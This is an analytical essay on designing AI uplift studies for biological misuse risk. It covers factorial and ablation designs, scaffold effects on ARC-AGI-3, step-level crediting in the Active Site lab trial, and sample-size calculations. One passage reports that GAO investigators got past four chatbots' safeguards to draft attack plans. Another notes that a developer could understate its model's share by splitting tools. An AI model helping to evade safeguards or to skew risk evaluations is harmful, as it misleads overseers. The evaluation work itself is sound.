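Often only some people have the toolkit. An official can then estimate the model's average effect by weighting the two simple effects by the size of each group. If 80% of the people of concern have the toolkit, the model adds 32 points on average in Case A and 17 in Case B. The Shapley value of 27.5 would be the right forecast only if half of them had it. This calculation assumes that people with and without the toolkit are otherwise alike, which is doubtful if those who find the best tools are also the most skilled.

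### Five tools and 32 combinations

A real toolkit has several parts, and researchers may want to know which ones the model's effect depends on. Each additional on-off tool doubles the number of cells. A study of the tested model, an open-weight model, web search, code execution and a design program would have 32 cells (2⁵), from which researchers could estimate five main effects and 26 interactions, ten of them pairwise. Dividing the 153 novices of the 2025 laboratory trial among 32 cells would put fewer than five people in each, although the estimate of each main effect would use data from all 153.

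The Shapley value also becomes less useful as the list of tools grows. With five components, the tested model is added last in a fifth of the possible orders, so the comparison that matters most for its release gets only a fifth of the weight. The result also depends on how researchers divide the toolkit. Suppose success is 10% with no components and 60% with any of them. If the components are the tested model and one toolkit, each gets 25 percentage points. If researchers split the toolkit into two programs, either of which would be enough, each of the three components gets 16.7 points. The model's share falls by a third although the model is unchanged. A developer could therefore make its model look less important by listing the other tools separately.

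Main effects can't safely be treated as shares of the total gain. With five components (the model and four tools), the model's main effect is the equally weighted average of its effects across the 16 combinations of the other four. With two components, this average equals the Shapley value, but with three or more it usually differs, and the main effects may not add up to the total gain.

A fractional factorial design runs only some of the cells. The standard half fraction for five tools has 16, for example all the combinations with one, three or five tools. Researchers can still estimate all five main effects, but each estimate also includes the interaction among the other four tools. Similarly, each two-tool interaction can't be separated from the interaction among the other three. This mixing, called aliasing, does little harm if interactions among three or more tools are small. That assumption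 works well in many industrial experiments but is risky for tools that form a chain.

Suppose the tested model adds nothing, and the success rate is 10% unless people have all four outside tools, when it rises to 60%. This half fraction omits every combination of exactly four of the five tools, counting the model as one, so everyone with all four outside tools also has the model. Success averages 16.25% across the eight cells with the model and 10% across the eight without it. The study would therefore estimate the model's effect at 6.25 percentage points, when the outside tools caused the whole difference.

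The design also lacks the most relevant comparison, which is between a group with every tool and a group with every tool except the tested model. No two of its cells differ by just one tool, so researchers could estimate the difference between those groups only by assuming that the complicated interactions are zero.

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a different half of the combinations. They can take the eight combinations of the four outside tools that include none, two or all of them, and run each with and without the tested model. This also makes 16 cells, including all four from the two-by-two design. In the same example, success averages 16.25% both with and without the model, so researchers would correctly conclude that the model adds nothing. They could no longer separate the interaction between search and code execution from that between the open-weight model and the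 design program, but this is usually a good trade-off in a study of the tested model.

If nobody needs to know which outside tool matters, it is simpler still to treat the toolkit as a single package, and the result then applies to that package. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly treats a single study as informative about one configuration, not about AI in general. One reason for this caution is that a model that adds 35 points to one toolkit may add 10 to another, as in Cases A and B.

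### Testing the person and the model separately

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a design with a person in place of the toolkit as the second component. Their minimum is three conditions: people without AI, AI without people, and people with AI. The fourth cell, with neither a person nor a model, needs no experiment because nothing happens in it. Besides the uplift ratio, they propose a synergy ratio,

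S = performance of people with AI ÷ the better of people alone and AI alone.

An S above 1 means that the combination scores higher than either of its parts alone. The uplift and synergy ratios can differ greatly for the same result. On the human pathogens test in the novice study by Zhang and colleagues, the uplift ratio was about 4, but the synergy ratio was almost exactly 1 because people with LLMs scored almost the same as the models did alone on average. Novices therefore did much better with the models but added almost nothing to what an average model could do alone.

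Low synergy doesn't make a model safer, because if the model can do the whole task alone, a malicious user needs only to ask. Vaccaro and colleagues include the AI-alone condition partly to detect when people are just passing on the model's output. Uplift is still the relevant measure for a decision about access. Synergy is more useful for choosing what to test next, since a ratio near 1 suggests that tests without people may be a fair guide to that task.

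The three conditions don't separate the tested model's effect from that of its tools. People without AI still have their ordinary tools, and people with AI use the interface they would have in real life, which may include search and code execution. Vaccaro and colleagues partly address this by asking researchers to specify in advance, and vary where possible, five things that could increase uplift: familiarity or training, the scaffold, the computing power a model uses when it answers, specialised training of the model, and repeated use. Varying all five as on-off factors would again take 32 cells, plus the comparison with people who have no AI.

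### METR's comparison of two models

Some experimental conditions are hard to fill because people don't want to be assigned to them. METR found in an experiment with data from February to June 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. It began a second experiment that August with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider its data unreliable, as they explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who volunteered. Time records were unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once.

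If people refused to work without AI, this would be a problem for half the cells in a factorial study. Random assignment can't correct for refusals that come before it, because the people who gain most from AI may never enter the study. Paid novices doing an unfamiliar biology task may object less than professional programmers, but novices who rely on chatbots every day could still decline to take part.

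METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR reports as a speed-up of 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4).

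The estimate measures the effect of replacing one model with another. It doesn't show what Fable 5 adds to a toolkit that already includes Opus 4.6, or what either model adds for someone with no AI. A ratio of times can also exaggerate a small difference in results. If progress slows towards the end of a task, people with the better model may reach the other group's final result hours earlier and still finish only slightly ahead.

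The clock counted active human work, so the ratio for elapsed time could differ. A model that works unattended for an hour saves a person effort even if the project takes just as long. The evidence is also preliminary, because it comes from one task in a pilot and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts. The 1.8 suggests that the method can detect a difference between models, but results from other tasks are needed before anyone uses it as a general figure for researcher uplift.

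Researchers could use the same approach to study the effect of tools by varying both the model and the toolkit. Half of the people using each model would also get a design program or a more capable scaffold. Every participant would have AI, so nobody would have a reason to refuse. Comparing the newer model's lead with and without the extra software would show whether the lead depends on it.

### GPT-6 Astra under two scaffolds

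Tests without human participants show how large a scaffold's effect can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and its scores measure how efficiently a model solves them compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for OpenAI's September 2026 model under two scaffolds. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold is the same for every company's model and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward during a game. The other scaffold, the Provider Adapter, also uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

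The headline scores are 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but the model's reasoning effort was set to "max" for the first and "high" for the second. ARC Prize's full results allow a comparison at each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
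| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

This factorial experiment with 12 cells has a large negative interaction between reasoning effort and scaffold. Raising the reasoning effort from none to max adds 27.5 points with the Standard scaffold but 1.9 with the Provider Adapter. A tester who had only one of these scaffolds would conclude either that reasoning effort is very important or that it hardly matters, depending on the scaffold. Part of the interaction arises because a score of 96.7% leaves almost no room for improvement. On harder games, reasoning effort might matter with both scaffolds.

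At maximum effort, the test also cost ARC Prize less with the adapter ($17,332) than with the Standard scaffold ($26,098). A comparison at equal spending could favour the adapter even more than one at equal effort.

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% on that scaffold, so the like-for-like gap is about 55 points instead of 92. The other 37 points come from the change of scaffold and reasoning effort.

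That subtraction gives Astra's lead under only one scaffold. Its lead with the adapter depends on what Sol would score with the adapter on the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results on a different set, the public games, where Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. If Sol gained the same 25 points on the games used for Astra, it would score about 33%, and Astra's lead with the adapter at maximum effort would be about 66 points. If Sol's score nearly tripled, as it did on the public games, it would score about 22%, and Astra's lead would be about 76 points. Both estimates are guesses, the first assuming that the settings add a fixed number of points and the second that they multiply the score.

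OpenAI's experiment has a similar gap. The company says that retaining the model's reasoning helped it learn over time and that condensing conversations then improved the score further, but it reports scores only with both settings off and with both on. Two more runs, each with a single setting on, would have shown whether either setting produced most of the gain.

Better scaffolds may also close the gap between models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own open-source scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The scaffold let the model search a log of its moves and write programs, and the model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. The two scores probably come from different sets of games, since 25 is also the number of public games. If the developer's result holds up, a model that scored less than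 half as much as Astra with the Standard scaffold can match Astra when given a better scaffold, at least on games this easy for both.

### Whether the scaffold belongs to the model

A scaffold's effect counts as part of the tested model's only if people can't get the scaffold without the model. Anyone can download an open-source scaffold and use it with many models, so it belongs in the outside toolkit, and both arms of an uplift study should have it. Astra's hidden reasoning reaches users only with the model, through OpenAI's service. A control group can't use it with another company's model, so its effect belongs to the release.

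The answer could be different for a thief who copied the model's parameters, because the thief might not have the software that stores and condenses the model's reasoning. A study of theft should therefore test the model with scaffolds that outsiders could get or build, which may be nearly as good as the original software.

ARC Prize defends the Standard scaffold as a consistent way to compare models, while OpenAI prefers to test models with the settings it uses in its own products. OpenAI's approach is better for estimating misuse, because a real user would have those settings and a test without them could make a dangerous model look weak. The Standard scaffold is more useful for comparing companies, but using the same scaffold doesn't guarantee equal treatment. It discards a model's hidden reasoning, which does less harm to a model that writes good notes than to one that relies on that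 reasoning.

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a scaffold that let it run code, and the model built maze solvers, planners and other small programs for individual games. The human participants had no such tools, so ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. To separate the two, testers would need to run other models with the same ability to execute code, and perhaps with the programs that Astra wrote.

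### What agent-only ablations can replace

Factorial designs are much easier to run with agents than with people. The 12 cells of the Astra experiment cost about $359,000, or $30,000 each, compared with about $930,000 for one extra arm of the 2025 laboratory trial. Simpler agent tasks, such as those in *ReproBAIT*, cost far less. Researchers can also start each agent with no memory of other runs, whereas a person who has worked with a tool can't forget what they learned from it.

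Agent-only ablations can replace human trials for questions about the software itself. Researchers can use them to test whether a model needs code execution to finish a calculation, whether a scaffold loses information during a long task, or whether two design programs do the same job. They can also retest every combination when a developer updates the model. If a tool makes no difference to several agents, and people would use it only through an agent, researchers have little reason to test it with human participants.

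In an ablation without people, removing the tested model from an agent leaves nothing to choose or operate the tools. Researchers can substitute another model and measure the effect of the replacement, or they can use a fixed pipeline, as Kim and Romero did for protein design. Neither shows what a person would achieve with the toolkit alone, so neither can measure the tested model's uplift for that person.

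Agents and people may also benefit from different tools. An agent that has memorised the relevant facts may lose little without web search, while a novice using the same model may need search to check the model's answers. An ablation run only with agents would then underestimate how much search helps novices. It could also overestimate how much code execution helps them, if agents use it constantly but many novices never turn it on.

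An effect that is clear in tests with agents can shrink when a project has later steps. Suppose an agent produces a usable design in 80% of attempts with a design program and 40% without it, so the program adds 40 percentage points. If only a quarter of testers can then carry out the laboratory work, whichever usable design they have, people complete the project 20% of the time with the program and 10% without it, a difference of 10 points.

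Agent tests are most useful for deciding which human groups to recruit. Researchers could run agents with all 16 combinations of four outside tools, replacing the tested model with an open-weight one in half the runs, to see which combinations change the tested model's lead most. They could then recruit one group of people to use all four tools with the tested model and another to use them without it, because a release decision depends on that comparison. If the agent results suggested that one tool strongly changes the tested model's effect, researchers could add a second pair of groups without that tool to test whether the same is true for people.

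## Crediting steps from the record of a tester's work

Comparing randomly assigned groups shows how much the tested model adds over a whole task, but not at which step it helped or what testers took from other sources. In 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, got past the safeguards of four chatbots and built attack plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify where details in the plans had come from.

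In step-level attribution, researchers try to determine from records what each model or tool contributed to a tester's work. They divide the task into steps and log every prompt, search, tool call and action. For each step, they mark which source supplied what the tester used, then judge whether the step would have succeeded without that source.

### Consulted, used or necessary

Researchers need different evidence to show that a tester consulted the model, used its answer, or needed that answer. A prompt in the log proves that the tester consulted the model. To show that the tester used the answer, researchers have to find it in the tester's later work, such as the same figure in a notebook a few minutes after the reply. The log can't show whether the tester needed the answer, because that depends on what would have happened without it. A tester who copied a figure from the model might otherwise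 have found it with a search ten minutes later.

Testers' own opinions are weak evidence of whether they needed the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that people in the LLM arm of the Active Site trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the LLM arm came to think the models helped them less, even though they succeeded at cell culture sooner than the Internet arm. People in the Internet arm grew more convinced that LLMs would have helped, but they were guessing about tools they didn't have.

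### One log and two crediting rules

In an invented example, a tester has to work out how much paint to buy for a room with 45 square metres of wall. The tester may use an open-weight model, the tested model and web search.

| Time | What the tester does | Source | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Asks how much paint to buy | Open-weight model | 4.5 litres, at 10 square metres per litre |
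| 10:06 | Pastes in the draft and asks for a check | Tested model | The walls need two coats, so 9 litres |
| 10:09 | Looks up the paint | Web search | The maker's page, which confirms 10 square metres per litre |
| 10:11 | Submits 9 litres | – | Correct |

One possible rule gives all the credit to the source of the submitted answer. The tester submitted the tested model's figure, so the tested model gets full credit.

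Another rule credits a source only if the step would have failed without it. Suppose the maker's page also says that walls need two coats. A coder might reason that the tester would have read this and doubled the draft without the tested model's help, so the tested model gets no credit. The other sources get none either, because the tester could have got 9 litres from the tested model alone. If the page didn't mention coats, the tested model would get full credit under both rules, so the rules disagree here only because of a line that the tester may never have read.

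A trial could show how often that line matters. Suppose all 100 testers with the tested model submit the right answer, and 70 of 100 testers without it do too, because they notice the line about coats. The uplift is 30 percentage points. If every log in the first group looked like the one above, a coder applying the source-of-answer rule would credit the model with 100 successes. A coder applying the necessity rule would have to guess which 30 of those testers needed the model. Shapley values would divide the credit without guessing, but calculating them requires success rates for every combination of tools, and a log covers only the combination that the tester had.

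### Recoding the Active Site notebooks

The most detailed published use of step records concerns the Active Site trial. In that trial, access to LLMs did not significantly raise the share of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks. The result was puzzling because o3, which participants could use, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR's post on the trial notes. Some people took the result as proof that hands-on skill was the barrier, and others thought the mid-2025 models were not good enough.

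Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reconstructed participants' timelines and read their conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report the findings on the cloning task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They concentrated on how participants chose materials and a method before starting the laboratory work, which could be done entirely on a computer. They picked this step because nobody could finish the task without getting it right, they expected LLMs to be good at it, and they could check the outcome in participants' notebooks.

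The original coding made this step look easy, because 56 of the 60 people in the LLM arm who requested any materials had requested the correct ones. But many had asked for several options, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded the step according to what each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the cloning task | People in the LLM arm |
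|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Requested the correct materials (original coding) | 56 |
| Used a correct combination in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The number of successes is the same under both codings, but the failures move to a different step. Under the original coding, 4 people failed at the choice of materials and 44 at the laboratory work. Under the new one, 31 failed at the choice of materials or method and only 17 at the laboratory work. The apparent success rate of the hands-on step rises accordingly:

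original coding: 12 ÷ 56 = 21%

new coding: 12 ÷ 29 = 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may partly explain the trial's low uplift, and that lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. The transcripts support their explanation because they show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. A wrong choice recorded in a notebook doesn't prove that a model recommended it.

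The recoding covers only the LLM arm, which limits what it can explain about uplift. The Internet arm succeeded at cloning about as often as the LLM arm. If people in the Internet arm chose workable materials and methods just as often, the models failed to help with a step where better advice could have made a difference. If they chose workable ones more often, the models' advice may have led to worse choices. Recoding the Internet arm's notebooks in the same way would help distinguish these cases.

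### The retest with 2026 models

The SecureBio and RAND researchers also compared the 2025 models' advice with that of 2026 models. They report that the newer models give more accurate advice, no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and handle poorly written prompts much better. They expect that future trials with such models could find more uplift.

Improvement of this kind is common. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) rechecked 50 widely cited findings about LLMs on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It classed 44% of the findings as expired, mostly failures that newer models no longer show, and another 34% as weakened.

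However, better advice helps only people who can carry it out. Suppose a 2026 model had given all 60 people a workable choice of materials and method, and the 12 who succeeded had still done so. The total number of successes would then have been between 12, if none of the 31 people with unworkable choices could have done the laboratory work, and 43, if all of them could have. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how those 31 would have done, because the records don't show any of them attempting the laboratory work with a workable choice.

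Replaying old conversations also makes a retest less realistic. A person who got a correct answer to an early question would probably have asked different questions afterwards, so the later prompts no longer fit the new model's replies. Testing only the first reply avoids this problem but doesn't measure how well the model helps someone recover from a mistake.

### Why 41% is not a causal estimate

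Rodriguez and colleagues write that the success rate if everyone had received good advice "could be as high as" 41%. They add that nobody can know whether the people who chose the wrong materials would have failed in the laboratory anyway. Those people might well have failed, because the care needed to choose the right materials may also help with laboratory work.

A hypothetical group of 60 people, half of them careful and half careless, shows how much this could matter. Of the 30 careful people, 24 choose workable materials and a workable method, and half of those 24 succeed in the laboratory. Of the 30 careless people, 5 make a workable choice, but none can do the laboratory work. As in the real trial, 29 people reach the laboratory step with a workable choice and 12 of them (41%) succeed. But if all 60 had been given workable materials and a workable method, only half of the careful people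 would have succeeded, which is 15 of the 60, or 25%.

Using each person's last attempt may also have raised the laboratory success rate. Anyone who succeeded had a workable last attempt by definition, but participants could try as often as they liked, so someone who failed in the laboratory with a workable choice of materials may have moved on to an unworkable one. The new coding would count that person as having failed at the choice of materials and leave out the laboratory failure. If this happened to 5 of the 31 people with unworkable last attempts, the laboratory success rate would fall from 12 out of 29 (41%) to 12 out of 34 (35%). The 41% is imprecise in any case, because with only 29 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

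Comparing the two arms at a late step introduces a different bias, because the model can affect who reaches that step. Suppose each arm has 50 strong and 50 weak testers, and the model helps only the weak testers, and only with the first step. At the second step, strong testers succeed 60% of the time and weak ones 20%, with or without the model.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
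| Strong testers who pass the first step | 40 | 40 |
| Weak testers who pass the first step | 10 | 40 |
| People who pass the second step | 26 of 50 (52%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |

The model seems to lower success at the second step by 12 points, but it has no effect there, and six more people finish the task with it. Only comparing everyone assigned to each arm avoids this bias, and that comparison gives 32 out of 100 against 26 out of 100.

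### Randomising help at each step

Researchers can measure how much getting a step right raises the success rate by giving the correct input to randomly chosen people. In the invented group of 60, they could give a workable choice to a randomly chosen half just before the laboratory work. On average, 25% of that half would succeed, compared with 20% of the others, so the workable choice adds 5 percentage points. Someone who took the 41% at face value would have predicted a gain of 21 points.

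Researchers could measure the model's effect on the laboratory work itself by giving everyone the correct input and then randomising who may use the model for the rest of the task. If they also randomise access during the choice of materials, they have a two-by-two design in which the factors are steps instead of tools. Each estimate then applies to all testers, including those who would never have reached the later step by themselves.

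Researchers cannot get an end-to-end result by combining such step estimates. In the invented group, 48% of people make a workable choice unaided, and 25% can do the laboratory work when given one. Multiplying these rates gives 12%, but 20% of the group complete the whole task, because the same people tend to be good at both steps. Testers may also remember what a model told them at an earlier step, or work less well from a plan they did not make and do not understand. Researchers therefore still need some testers to do the whole task without a handover.

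Active Site removed one dependency between tasks by giving participants ready-made inputs for virus production, so those who failed at cloning could still attempt production. According to the paper, the researchers still could not cleanly separate the models' effect on any single task from the effects of prerequisites, the dates when tasks opened and participants' own choice of tasks.

### The Los Alamos pilot

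Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue from a smaller study that the record of what people do should matter as much as the final score. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the study, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a harmless three-day procedure in which each day's work depended on success the day before. The researchers randomly gave five employees OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five only the internet. Everyone could make two attempts.

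| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one on the first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Then passed day two | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Then passed day three | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

These results are compatible with uplift but provide little evidence for it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least as wide as the one on the first attempt (one finisher against three) would occur by chance about half the time. The perfect scores on day three show only that the four people who got that far could finish. The count of finishers is also uncertain, because the paper's text reports one more control participant succeeding on the second attempt, while its table lists two more. In each group, one person who passed all three days turned out not to have made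 the product.

Help from experts complicates the record further, because the expert could also deserve credit for a step. In a study by Romero-Severson and colleagues, a specialist offered help when participants got stuck, for example with writing another prompt, and those who could go no further received brief guidance before their second attempt. People without AI mostly managed the task, but the researchers caution that this help makes it hard to judge how difficult the task was.

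In preliminary work, the researchers watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see, listen and speak. Many found it distracting. Some disliked its voice or its frequent questions, and some struggled to point the camera at their work. It also told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Most came to rely on its written instructions. Switching to o1 seemed to solve these problems, but participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

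### Rich records or one prespecified outcome

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They want researchers to take many well-defined measurements at key points, including the number and type of mistakes, and to treat observations of how people use the model as an equally important outcome. They also recommend independent segments, which their own pilot lacked, so that people who fail one can still attempt the others. Researchers could use such records to find where a safeguard would work. For example, a model might refuse to give novices instructions for operating particular laboratory equipment.

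They also suggest running a few large studies to find where models help, then turning those points into benchmarks for new models. The SecureBio and RAND retest similarly uses a step where people had gone wrong to test models that did not exist during the trial.

Prespecifying the outcome helps because a detailed record gives researchers many chances to find a pattern that isn't there. If a model had no effect on any of 22 independent steps, and researchers tested each at the usual 5% level, they would have a 68% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²²). Steps in a real task are not independent, so the exact chance would differ, but the problem remains. If researchers can also choose how to divide the task and code the mistakes after seeing the results, they have even more freedom to find an effect or explain one away.

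Active Site followed this reasoning. Its researchers registered completion of the core tasks as the main outcome before the trial began, and they registered their statistical plan before learning who was in which arm. After the trial, they still had to lower the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They based the new threshold on what their own staff could achieve, and did so while the assignments were still hidden, so they could not have picked a threshold that favoured one arm.

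But a single yes-or-no outcome can give very little information. Active Site deliberately made the conditions very challenging for novices, which fits Romero-Severson and colleagues' preference for a task that few people can finish without AI. So few people in either arm finished the core sequence that the researchers had to look at intermediate steps to learn much about the models' effect. They had registered some partial outcomes in advance, and they present their finer step-by-step measures as a template for later studies.

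A study can therefore have both a prespecified main outcome and a detailed record. Romero-Severson and colleagues are right that a regulator looking for places to intervene needs more than one number. Their claim that uplift studies do not inform go/no-go decisions is too broad, because some developers' release policies depend on whether a model crosses a threshold. For those decisions, researchers should fix the main outcome, the list of steps and the coding rules before the trial, and use any pattern they notice afterwards to plan the next study.

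### Making the coding reliable

Crediting steps requires judgment, so at least two people should code the same logs independently. The percentage of steps on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose each coder marks the model as necessary for 80 of 100 steps, and they agree on 74 steps. Coders who assigned their 80 marks at random would agree on 68 steps on average (64 where both said yes and 4 where both said no). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

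kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these coders barely agree. Researchers can expect better agreement on whether a tester consulted the model, which the log shows, than on whether the tester needed it, so they should report agreement separately for each claim. High agreement doesn't prove the coders are right, because both may have the same mistaken idea of what a novice could have found by searching.

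Coders also need to work without knowing how each tester's attempt ended. A coder who knows that someone failed may search that person's notebook harder for a mistake. In the cloning task, if a second reader judged 5 of the 29 workable choices unworkable, and all 5 came from people who failed, the success rate of the laboratory step would rise from 41% to 50%. Hiding the arm also matters, because a coder who expects the model to help may credit it more generously.

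Researchers can hide a tester's arm more easily when assessors examine physical samples than when they read logs. In the Active Site trial, two coordinators who had no role in assessment collected samples under coded identities and mixed those from both arms before anyone tested them. Anyone who reads a chat transcript can see that the tester had a model. Researchers can get around this by having one person extract each decision from the notebook without noting its source, a second judge whether the decision was correct, and a third match it to the logs. Removing the models' names from the logs also helps when testers used several models, although a coder may recognise a model by its style.

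Coding the record cannot recover what testers thought but did not type. A tester may remember a fact from school, notice an error while washing glassware, or combine an idea from a video with one from the previous day's chat. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise observers to document how people interact with the model, and not to infer what they think or feel. Researchers could ask testers to explain each important decision as they make it, but stopping to explain may lead testers to catch mistakes, so both arms would need the same interruptions.

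A model can also change what people do without giving them an answer that a coder could trace. In the Active Site trial, more people in the LLM arm started the tasks. If a chatbot's encouragement kept someone working for another week, the log of their success might contain only a video and a notebook entry, and a coder would give the model no credit. A comparison of the randomly assigned arms would still include that effect.

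## How many participants the extra arms require

Comparing randomly assigned arms is useful only if the arms are large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. Each extra arm needs its own participants, so the number of participants often determines which questions about the toolkit a study can answer.

### Power and the size of an arm

By chance, a trial can find an effect when the model makes no difference (a false positive) or miss a real effect (a false negative). Researchers limit false positives by calling a result significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and the usual target is 80%. Under these conventions, the accepted risk of a false negative (20%) is four times that of a false positive (5%) (Wharton business school guide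 to sample sizes, 2021).

To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, researchers need roughly this many people in each arm:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

For a two-sided 5% test, which looks for a change in either direction, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. The part in square brackets measures how much results vary by chance. The difference between the success rates is squared, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people.

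In the invented Cases A and B, 60% of people succeed with both the toolkit and the tested model. With the toolkit alone, 25% succeed in Case A and 50% in Case B. The number of people needed per arm is therefore

Case A: 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.35² ≈ 28

Case B: 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 385,

rounded up to whole people. A trial needs 56 participants in Case A and 770 in Case B. The stronger toolkit in Case B multiplies the sample by almost 14.

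Other versions of the formula give slightly different answers. One common version requires 31 people per arm in Case A. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates 393 per group for a gap almost the same size as Case B's. When testers work in teams, n is the number of teams, so RAND's 45 planners provided only 15 results.

Most uplift studies are too small to reliably detect the gain in Case B. Of the 16 studies in Paskov and colleagues' *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), only three had more than 1,000 participants. A trial of the median size, 110 people split equally between two arms, would have a 98% chance of detecting the gain in Case A but an 18% chance in Case B.

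### Why interactions need more people

An interaction is harder to detect because its estimate combines the random errors of four groups. In Case A, the model adds 20 percentage points without the toolkit and 35 with it, an interaction of 15 points. The formula is the same, except that the square brackets now contain one term for each of the four cells:

7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1875 + 0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 254 people per cell.

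That is about 1,000 people in total. A trial with 28 people per cell, enough to detect the 35-point gain, would have a 15% chance of detecting the interaction.

The statistician Andrew Gelman explains a rule of thumb for such cases in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). A main effect compares one half of the participants with the other. An interaction compares two differences, each based on half the participants, so its standard error is twice as large. To detect an interaction as large as the main effect, researchers need four times as many participants. If the interaction is half as large, the number quadruples again, to 16 times the original sample.

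In Case A, about 76 people in total are enough to detect the main effect of 27.5 points. If the chance variation is calculated from the same success rates, detecting an interaction of 27.5 points would take about 300 people, and detecting one of 13.75 points would take about 1,200.

The factor of 16 depends on assuming that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. Gelman considers this a reasonable default when a treatment works fairly consistently across groups, but tools that replace each other can interact much more strongly. In Case B, the interaction is 35 points, which is larger than the main effect, so 54 people per cell (216 in total) would be enough. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to expect an interaction to need about four times the sample of a main effect, but that sample is too small if the interaction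 is smaller than the main effect.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, similarly warns about adding a second factor to an earlier two-group study. If that study needed 100 people and the new factor reduces the effect by 70%, the four-group study needs 800. An uplift study would face this problem if a model helped people 70% less when they already had an open-weight model.

A small study can also exaggerate the interactions it does detect. A trial with 80% power to detect a main effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction half as large. Gelman calculates that interaction estimates that reach significance in such a trial average more than three times the true effect. Researchers with too few participants should report the interaction with its confidence interval and not use significance to decide whether it exists.

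### What the Active Site null result rules out

The Active Site trial was reasonably planned but still had too little power. Based on pilot simulations, the researchers expected 58.5% of the Internet arm to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but the actual rates were 18% and 12%. About 75 people per arm would have given the trial 90% power with a one-sided test if success rates for the whole core sequence had been as high as the researchers expected.

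In the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, only 6.6% of the Internet arm completed the core tasks. With about 77 people in each arm, a two-sided test would have 80% power only if the LLM arm's success rate were at least about 22%, more than three times the Internet arm's rate. The paper reports that the trial's one-sided test had 36% power if LLMs doubled the odds of success and 73% if they tripled them. Starting from the Internet arm's rate, doubling and tripling the odds would give success rates of about 12% and 17%.

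Detecting a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would take 318 people per arm. At the average cost per participant that METR reports for the trial, this would come to about $7.9 million, though the real figure would be lower because some costs are fixed.

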